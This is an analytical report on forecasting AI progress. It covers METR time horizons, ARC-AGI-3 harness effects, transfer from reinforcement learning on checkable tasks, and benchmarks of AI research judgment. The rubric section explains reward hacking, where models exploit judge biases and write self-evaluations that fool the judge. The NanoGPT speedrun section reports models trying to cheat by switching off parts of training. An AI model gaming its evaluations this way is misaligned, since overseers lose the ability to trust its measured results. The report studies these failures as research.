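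The records come from a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. Drivers might use the software only where they expect it to work, which would lengthen the estimated horizon. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the figures needed for a comparison. The estimate therefore describes Tesla's software up to mid-2025, not the best AI driving.

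Driving was also the only domain that METR measured in everyday use. With only one such case, we can't tell whether progress was slow because driving is unusually hard or because progress is generally slower in the real world than on benchmarks.

There is even less evidence on robots. METR's sample includes RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, but METR's summary of the results does not discuss RLBench. METR took the human times from the length of the demonstrations supplied with 18 of the tasks. Short tasks in a simulator are also quite different from physical work in a house or factory. This study gives almost no support to a forecast that software progress will soon spread to physical work.

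### When longer tasks are not much harder

A time horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder. METR left video out of its main comparison because it suspects that a question about a long video takes not many more steps to answer than one about a short clip. On Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes. Because a person can skip through a long video to find the answer, that horizon doesn't mean the model could do 16 hours of human work.

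The same problem affects the broadest study of work outside software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on about 12,000 examples of tasks from nearly every kind of occupation. People with relevant job experience rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. Overall, 60% of the answers met that standard, and making a task ten times longer lowered this share by only about 6.6 percentage points.

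Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of work tasks leading models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. This looks faster than progress in software, but success on these tasks falls only slowly as they get longer, so a small gain in success corresponds to a large increase in task length and shortens the doubling time. When they refitted Kwa and colleagues' data, the slope was four times as steep. With that slope, the same gain in success would have given a doubling time of almost 11 months. METR's cross-domain study would have excluded the work-task data, because it drops a benchmark if, for most models, the odds of failure rise less than 1.28-fold per doubling of task length. In the work tasks, they rise about 1.08-fold.

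Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, leading models improved from 60% to 70% over those 15 months, so their odds of success grew about 1.4-fold a year. On METR's suite, a four-month doubling time implies that the odds on a task of fixed length grow about sixfold a year. At these rates, models would take a year and a half to go from 20% to 80% success in software and nearly eight years on the work tasks.

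Some of this difference may come from grading. If evaluators disagree about what a manager would accept, scores stay closer to the middle than they would under an automatic test, and improvement looks slower. Errors in the reported task lengths could also flatten the slope, though Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap with METR.

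The results show improvement across many kinds of work. Acceptance ranged from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for the written side of installation and repair, and newer models did better by similar amounts in most job families. But the sample favours AI. The researchers kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They put all the necessary information in each prompt and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. Models did not have to open files, find out what a client wanted or deal with colleagues. Those steps may account for much of the time in a job that takes a person two days, which could be another reason why task length mattered so little.

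Mertens and colleagues expect that, if the trend continues, models will produce acceptable answers to most of these tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power and progress in algorithms may slow.

### A profile of ten abilities

Another way to compare domains is to score a model against a person on each ability separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, worth ten points each. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results.

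| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Seven of the ten abilities improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the other three did not change. A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories because a model stops learning from experience when its training ends. Developers work around this by giving the model long documents and records of past work to read, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

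The scale stops at human proficiency, so it cannot record gains in mathematics beyond GPT-5's full marks. The total can also overstate a system's ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strong abilities hide missing ones. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this and recommend reporting the whole profile, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would still be badly impaired. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both models zero, because each scores zero on at least one ability.

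In August 2026, the project's official site still listed only these two models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, if it ran in software that lets it act as an agent, but this is an informal judgment rather than a new score.

Progress has also varied between skills within vision. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, scores rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, they rose from 38.8% to 59.7%. But on IntPhys 2, where a model must judge whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did barely better than guessing.

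Models may fail some visual reasoning tests because they misread the images. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that uses patterns of shapes, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received a written description instead of the picture, which was enough to beat most people. If perception is the obstacle, better vision alone could let models use a good deal of reasoning ability they already have.

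Khoja, who also worked on the AGI definition, gives a 50% chance that a public model will score above 95 by the end of 2028. He and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fix most of the weak abilities, but think long-term memory needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja later wrote, in a note added to their essay, that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast.

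### ARC-AGI-3, a weak spot that closed fast

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well AI learns something new. A model has to play unfamiliar games, figure out how they work, and carry what it learns from one level to the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games leave out the cultural knowledge models usually rely on. At launch, the best model scored about 0.5%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that François Chollet, the researcher behind the tests, said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

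The improvement took less than six months. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model on games that the foundation keeps private. The model played through the Standard harness, software that passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves. This harness also lets the model keep notes of its own choosing as it plays.

Astra also scored 99.9%, but with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories so that earlier work stays available. Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol used the Standard harness, so the gap reflects both a better model and better memory. The fair comparison is between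 Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both with the Standard harness. The harness alone made a large difference. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already found in July that the official harness was holding its models back. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the two settings preserved the model's reasoning and compressed its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. Part of this weakness therefore came from models losing track of their own work rather than from a lack of reasoning ability, and engineers could fix that without training a new model.

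The harness can't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, because both results used the standard one. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes researchers who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation instead of general intelligence, but that criticism applies better to the 99.9% result. ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This looks like an ability that could be useful elsewhere.

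But developers had good reason to work on this weakness, since the test was prominent, part of it was public, and software could grade every game. Because the scored games were hidden, Astra must have learned to handle new examples of this kind of puzzle, whether or not OpenAI trained it on similar ones. ARC Prize does not consider a saturated score proof of AGI, because its games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

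A rise on unrelated tasks over the same period would be better evidence of general improvement. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the share of freelance projects that the best models complete acceptably rose from 2.5% to about 20% in a year. But that rise is much smaller than the one on ARC-AGI-3, and developers may have trained for freelance work as well.

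## How training concentrates gains, and how far they transfer

Since late 2024, developers have had a very effective way to train models for particular tasks, but it works best where a computer can check the answers. In his review of 2025, Andrej Karpathy calls this method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the major new stage in training language models (quoted in Willison 2025).

### Learning from checked answers

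In the older method, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate solutions that people or a stronger model have written. In reinforcement learning it gets no solution to imitate. It makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. One round of a common version works like this:

1. The developer gives the model a batch of problems that have known answers or tests.
2. The model writes several solutions to each problem, often 16. It chooses words partly at random, so the solutions differ.
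3. A program scores every solution. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the answer key, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
4. For each problem, the program subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage.
5. The training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the solutions with a positive advantage and less likely to write the others.

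Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves on some tries but not all. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 will contain a right solution only 15% of the time.

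The program usually scores only the result, so the model can reach it by any method. Karpathy writes that models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate steps without anyone showing them how.

The method requires scoring a very large number of solutions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models for 200 rounds, with 512 problems per round and 16 solutions per problem, or about 1.6 million solutions in total. An expert who spent five minutes on each would need almost 70 years of full-time work to grade them all.

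### Why code and mathematics came first

In an April 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy gives two reasons why AI has improved so much at programming. Programs either pass their tests or fail them, which suits reinforcement learning, whereas writing is much harder to judge. Business customers also pay more for programming, so AI companies put most of their staff on it.

Karpathy contrasts OpenAI's free voice mode, which answers simple questions badly, with its paid programming agent, which can spend an hour reorganising a large body of code. Willison points out that the voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model, so the contrast is partly a difference between products. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes a better example from a talk in which Karpathy complains that a single model, Claude Opus 4.7, can rework 100,000 lines of code but tells him to walk to a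 car wash, even though he needs to bring his car.

His two reasons lead to different forecasts. If programming improved mainly because companies worked on it, they could get similar gains elsewhere by moving staff. If it improved mainly because programs are easy to test, extra staff would achieve little in other fields until someone found a way to score the work. Both are true of programming, so we can't tell from its success which matters more. Dubach also cites the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a sign that ability depends on what companies put into training.

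In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He calls this "verifier's law". A task suits training if people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the score closely tracks quality and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. For example, a sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Testing a new diet takes years, even though proposing one takes only a moment.

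Wei expects the result to be jagged, with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so this record is weak evidence about hard-to-check tasks.

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes that training on the public web gave models broad knowledge, but progress became harder once companies had used nearly all of that data. To improve a model in one area of healthcare or finance, they may have to find or generate data on that subject and clean it. To teach it to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. People generalise much further from much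 less practice. Ng concludes that language models won't lead to general AI within a few years, but he still expects piecemeal work and limited generalisation to keep progress rapid.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Karpathy wrote in his 2025 review that models improve sharply "in the vicinity of" verifiable domains (quoted in hsu.cy, 2025). Researchers can measure how far these gains extend by training a model in one domain and testing it in others.

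Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. They trained one copy on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, and another by supervised fine-tuning to imitate correct solutions from a larger Qwen model. The table gives the average score, in percent, for each group of four tests.

| Tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
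|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints the 51.0 as 60.0, which doesn't match the four scores used to calculate it. Both methods taught mathematics, but only reinforcement learning helped in all three groups. Supervised fine-tuning cut the score on simple tasks by more than half. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 published models. They think a model changes less when it learns from its own attempts. Reinforcement learning mainly altered how the model used logical words such as "but" and "so", while supervised fine-tuning also changed its use of many words unrelated to the task.

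Two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Cheng and colleagues later tested the same untrained model and found that it scored 54.3%. Most of the rise therefore probably reflects how Huan and colleagues tested the untrained model. The average gain on the other three reasoning tests was still a substantial 9.5 points.

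Cheng and colleagues also repeated the training, using 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' collection, and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table shows some of their scores, in percent, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
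| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

Across the 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, with a median gain of just under two points. Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten, but it gained only about two points in mathematics, so it had little progress to transfer. The large gains on CoQA are doubtful evidence that reasoning transferred, because its questions require very little reasoning. The models may instead have learned to finish with a clear answer.

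Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. After training, the average number of different strategies in Qwen's solutions to a question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. This shift helps on tasks that need a favoured strategy and hurts on tasks that need a neglected one. For example, *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on the visual game FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid of ice, lowered scores on a visual version of the number puzzle 2048. It attributes the largest drops in score to default strategies that work in the training game but fail in the other. Training on a broad mix of tasks transferred better.

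If training only changes preferences, it can't take a model far beyond what it could already do. One way to test this is to give the model many attempts at each problem. Before training, Qwen solved 16% of the AIME 2024 problems on an average single attempt, and 90% at least once in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards it solved 33% on a single attempt but only 83% within 1,024, so it had become more reliable on a slightly narrower range of problems. On BoxNet, a puzzle it rarely solved before training, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%, so training can also widen the range of problems a model can solve. But this gain may still come from making very rare strategies more common, which Cheng and colleagues show could raise such scores without any new strategy.

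How far skills transfer also depends on which skill the model practises. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers four domains and all 12 pairings in which a model trains in one and is tested in another. The score for each pairing is a statistical lower bound on accuracy. Nine of the 12 scores were higher than the untrained model's. Training in mathematics raised the score in every other domain, with the largest gain, 25.9 points, in general reasoning. Training in SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the mathematics score by four points.

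Gains can transfer between tasks that don't look alike. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), models trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, did better at simulated household chores than models trained on online shopping.

These experiments trained small models briefly in one or two domains. AI companies train much larger models in many domains at once, and that training may transfer better, as the broad mix did in *Gym-V*. Almost all the test tasks, like the training tasks, have checkable answers, so the results provide little evidence about how well gains transfer to tasks that require judgment.

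### Open-ended tasks and written rubrics

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) is more relevant to forecasts. It separately varies the problems a model practises on and how its answers are scored. One scoring method checks answers against a known solution, and the other uses a reward model, a second AI trained to predict which answers people prefer.

Transfer was stronger in one direction than the other. Practice on ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as practice on mathematics did. But models that learned from checked answers soon stopped improving at open-ended requests, whatever problems they practised on. Forecasts that extrapolate from code and mathematics to everything else depend on transfer in this weaker direction. The experiment covered only small models giving single replies without extended reasoning, and AI judges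 assessed the open-ended answers. Some of the gain from reward models may therefore come from learning to write what AI judges rate highly.

Developers can also try to make open-ended work checkable by writing a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a typical scheme, in which an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns 7 of the 10 points, so its reward is 0.7.

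The weakness of this method is that the model learns whatever the judge rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + random error

The bias can favour long answers, flattery, or answers that claim to be good. Suppose a judge gives an extra 0.1 to any answer that ends with a claim to have met every criterion. Among 16 equally good answers, those with the claim score above the group's average, so training makes the claim more common. After enough rounds every answer includes it, though the answers are no better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a similar case from an earlier experiment, in which models wrote long evaluations of their own work that fooled the judge.

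*Rubric Dropout* measures the problem by having a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers as the training judge every 20 rounds. If the training judge's scores rise faster than the stronger judge's, the model is learning to exploit the training judge's errors. A constant difference between the two doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't favor one answer over another. But the stronger judge can also be wrong, and this check would miss a model that exploits errors both judges share.

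*Rubric Dropout* leaves out some criteria at random in every round, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. It also cites 2026 findings that models learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers falls. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) instead tries to learn a reward that recognises expert writing, because models trained without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text.

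A checker that worked in every domain would remove much of the difference between code and other work. Rumours circulated in 2025 that OpenAI had built one. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, which discusses Karpathy's April 2026 post, nothing concrete had come of the rumours.

### A training task for every domain

People who expect broad progress can accept all these results and reply that it doesn't depend on transfer. If AI companies can build training tasks for any valuable domain, they can cover the economy one domain at a time. Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. For example, an answer key makes a mathematics problem trivial to mark, and thorough tests make a program easy to check. Some valuable problems don't even require ordinary generalisation, because people only want a single good answer. Wei's example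 is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking, and has worked on problems such as fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger one.

Training in several domains at once can also help. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems, Qwen scored 30.2% on the programming test CodeContests, up from 23.6% after training on mathematics alone. Its score on AIME 2024 also rose, from 33.1% to 46.2%. But it did slightly worse at using tools and following instructions than it had with mathematics alone, so adding a domain may cause losses that developers have to find and repair.

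The reply assumes that the number of domains is manageable. Suppose, for illustration, that a good set of training tasks costs $10 million. Covering 1,000 domains would cost $10 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford. If models generalise so narrowly that the same work splits into 100,000 domains, covering them all would cost $1 trillion. Transfer between neighbouring domains still matters, because it determines how many sets companies must build. They can reuse a set for later models, which spreads the cost, but only until a model solves every task in it. Companies also have little reason to pay for tasks that few customers need.

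Slow feedback is harder to overcome by spending more. Each round of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous round produced. If results take a week, 200 rounds would take almost four years, however many attempts the developer made in parallel. In Wei's diet example, where results take years, the same number of rounds would take centuries. Developers could use past records or a simulation instead, but then the model learns whatever the simulation rewards, including behavior it rewards by mistake.

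### The ceiling of a single training run

Even where checking is cheap and reliable, more of the same training eventually stops helping. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study how scores rise with computing power. They trained models mainly on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of them for testing, and fitted the curve

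R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the share of test solutions that are correct, R₀ is that share before training, C is the computing power used so far, and A is the ceiling. M is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The curve is a sigmoid when computing power is on a logarithmic scale. For a B of 2, close to the value for Khatri and colleagues' best recipe, it gives these shares of the total gain:

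| Computing power as a multiple of M | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total gain (%) | 6 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 94 | 98 |

In Khatri and colleagues' longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Sigmoid forecasts worked much better here than they did for METR's time horizons. The team could take many measurements under the same conditions, on problems like those used in training, and they knew the score couldn't pass 100%.

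Forecasts were less reliable when Cheng and colleagues tried the same curve on other kinds of test. Over the range they used for fitting, the curve was often hard to tell apart from a straight line against the logarithm of computing power, which has no ceiling. When they trained for longer, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off on several tests. The estimated ceilings also depended on how they measured training. For the second model on LiveCodeBench, the estimate was 48.5% when they used GPU-hours and 38% when they counted rounds.

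Khatri and colleagues' formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, and the performance ceiling moved when they changed the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs differed by only about two points. Letting the model write longer solutions slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and its ceiling was much higher. A run that levels off therefore shows the limit of one combination of model, problems and method. The next generation can start a new curve, as new types of engine did for the airspeed record.

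But the same curve suggests that AI companies can't rely on longer training runs alone. With a B of 2, going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes only four times as much compute. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. At that rate, a company that kept the same base model and the same problems would use up most of the available gain within a generation or two. To keep improving its models, it would need larger base models, new problems or better methods, and a curve fitted to the last run can't show how much any of these would add.

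## Research tasks that need judgment

Finding new training problems and better methods takes research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides AI research into implementation (writing code, debugging it and running experiments) and research taste (choosing a problem, designing experiments and deciding what to conclude from them). Much of the implementation is verifiable, but choosing a problem requires judgment.

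The scoring method also affects how capable AI appears. METR reports that models perform substantially worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work instead of by automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be too untidy to use. A low mark from human judges may therefore partly reflect a stricter standard, even when the task needs little judgment.

### Work that people have to score

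Kinniment and colleagues reported in their November 2026 update that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Both can be true if a design can count as a competent attempt without being useful enough for METR to spend money building it. In that case the models have improved, but we can't tell from verbal grades by how much, because the step from one grade to the next could be large or small.

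Zero useful designs can also hide a lot of progress. Suppose staff rate 20 designs from each model. If 3% of a model's designs are useful, there is a 54% chance that none of the 20 will be. If the next model doubles that rate to 6%, the chance is still 29%. Researchers could see zero both times and miss the doubling.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. In METR's update, these tasks also included scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

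*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models choose what to research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong preferences and high agreement. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

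With only 92 pairs, chance alone could move the model's score by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may be barely better than a coin toss. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between its score and the human figure. But the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which were worth doing, so the model could sometimes have been right where it disagreed with the researchers.

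### Questions from unpublished papers

A model that chooses badly between proposals could still do good research on a question someone else chose. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, tested this using "shadow evaluations". An AI agent gets the central question of a high-quality unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders know the subject much better than an ordinary reviewer would.

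Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major machine learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

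Good answers were possible, since the original authors had written good papers on the same questions. The study is strong evidence that completing the engineering doesn't guarantee a good answer. It is weak evidence about how often agents fail, because it covers only two papers and researchers who have just spent months on a question may undervalue an approach unlike their own.

### The cost of a faster training run

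In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. A program can measure the result, but people still have to decide which ideas are worth trying. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 recorded improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the speedrun to compare the costs of AI and human research.

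METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave estimates of about 16 hours of work per 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

METR then calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which AI and people would produce the same improvement. AI is cheaper only below that budget. For example, if people gain 1% for every $2,500 and a model has a horizon of $3,300, the model gains about 1.3% by spending that amount. Beyond that, people would gain more for the same money. METR's earlier tests showed a similar pattern, with AI agents often doing cheap, simple tasks faster than people but losing their advantage as budgets grew.

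Six models each worked alone on the project, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and AI use. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 produced a real speed-up of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 produced one of about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, people would have produced a speed-up of about 4% for $10,000.

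The models had a difficult starting point, the 78th record, because volunteers had already found the easier improvements. METR estimates that all the human work cost about $250,000. That is only about $700 for each successive 1% of the total 33-fold speed-up. If both estimates are right, early gains must have cost much less than $2,500. By the 78th record, a further 1% may have cost people more than METR's average.

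The speedrun's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project. He admired one low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5 but described most of the others as adjustments to settings. The models also tried to cheat several times, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. These shortcuts improved the measured time but would have been useless in practice.

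This experiment shows what AI can do alone, but most researchers use it as an assistant. In principle, a person who knew when to hand over the work could do better than either AI or people working alone. METR warns that this isn't guaranteed, because in some of its earlier tests people did worse with AI than without it.

### Twenty models on the same experiments

The best evidence on growth comes from *TasteVal*, because Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same eight research problems to 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The problems include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then plans the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours on one high-end AI chip or five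 days have passed. Since every Researcher has the same programmer, differences in the results should mainly reflect how well the Researchers plan and interpret experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem, after 4 to 16 hours of paid background reading. They had the same programmer and the same limits, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard for comparison.

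The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares only the final scores, on a scale where a deliberately poor solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1. The two measures differ in the made-up example below, where each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to the score and the model reaches any given score in half the expert's computing time.

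| Computing time (hours) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's score | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Model's score | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The model's compute multiplier is 2, because it reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40. Its performance multiplier is only 1.1. A model with a compute multiplier of 8 would have a performance multiplier of 1.3.

Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost on average about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven problems it did not refuse, but its interval of 0.76 to 3.81 is too wide to show whether it was better than the experts.

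The two measures give very different growth rates. The compute multiplier of leading models doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months throughout. At the recent rates, the compute multiplier would grow eightfold in nine months, while the performance multiplier would grow by about half.

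Diminishing returns could explain why only one measure sped up. In the made-up example, doubling a model's score from 0.1 to 0.2 takes one doubling of the compute multiplier, but doubling it from 0.5 to 1.0 takes five. If the score doubled every 14.6 months, the multiplier would also double every 14.6 months at first, and later about every three months. The real curves may have a different shape. This mechanism would also shorten the doubling time gradually, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn fit a sudden break at the release of GPT-5.2. Still, steady progress in final scores can look like a sharp acceleration when researchers measure it in computing time.

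The more useful measure depends on the forecast. If AI companies mainly lack computing power for experiments, a model that reaches nearly the same result with half the computing power is very valuable. If a problem requires a better result than experts have ever reached, the final score matters more.

Jaffe and Sherburn can't always compare a model with the experts directly, because GPT-4 is too weak and the newest models may pass the experts' best score early. They instead compare each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, Claude Opus 5.0 and the experts) is closest in release date, then convert the result to a multiplier relative to the experts. If a model is 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.5 times as efficient as the experts, the model's multiplier is 2.25. This extends the scale at both ends, but errors in the conversion also multiply.

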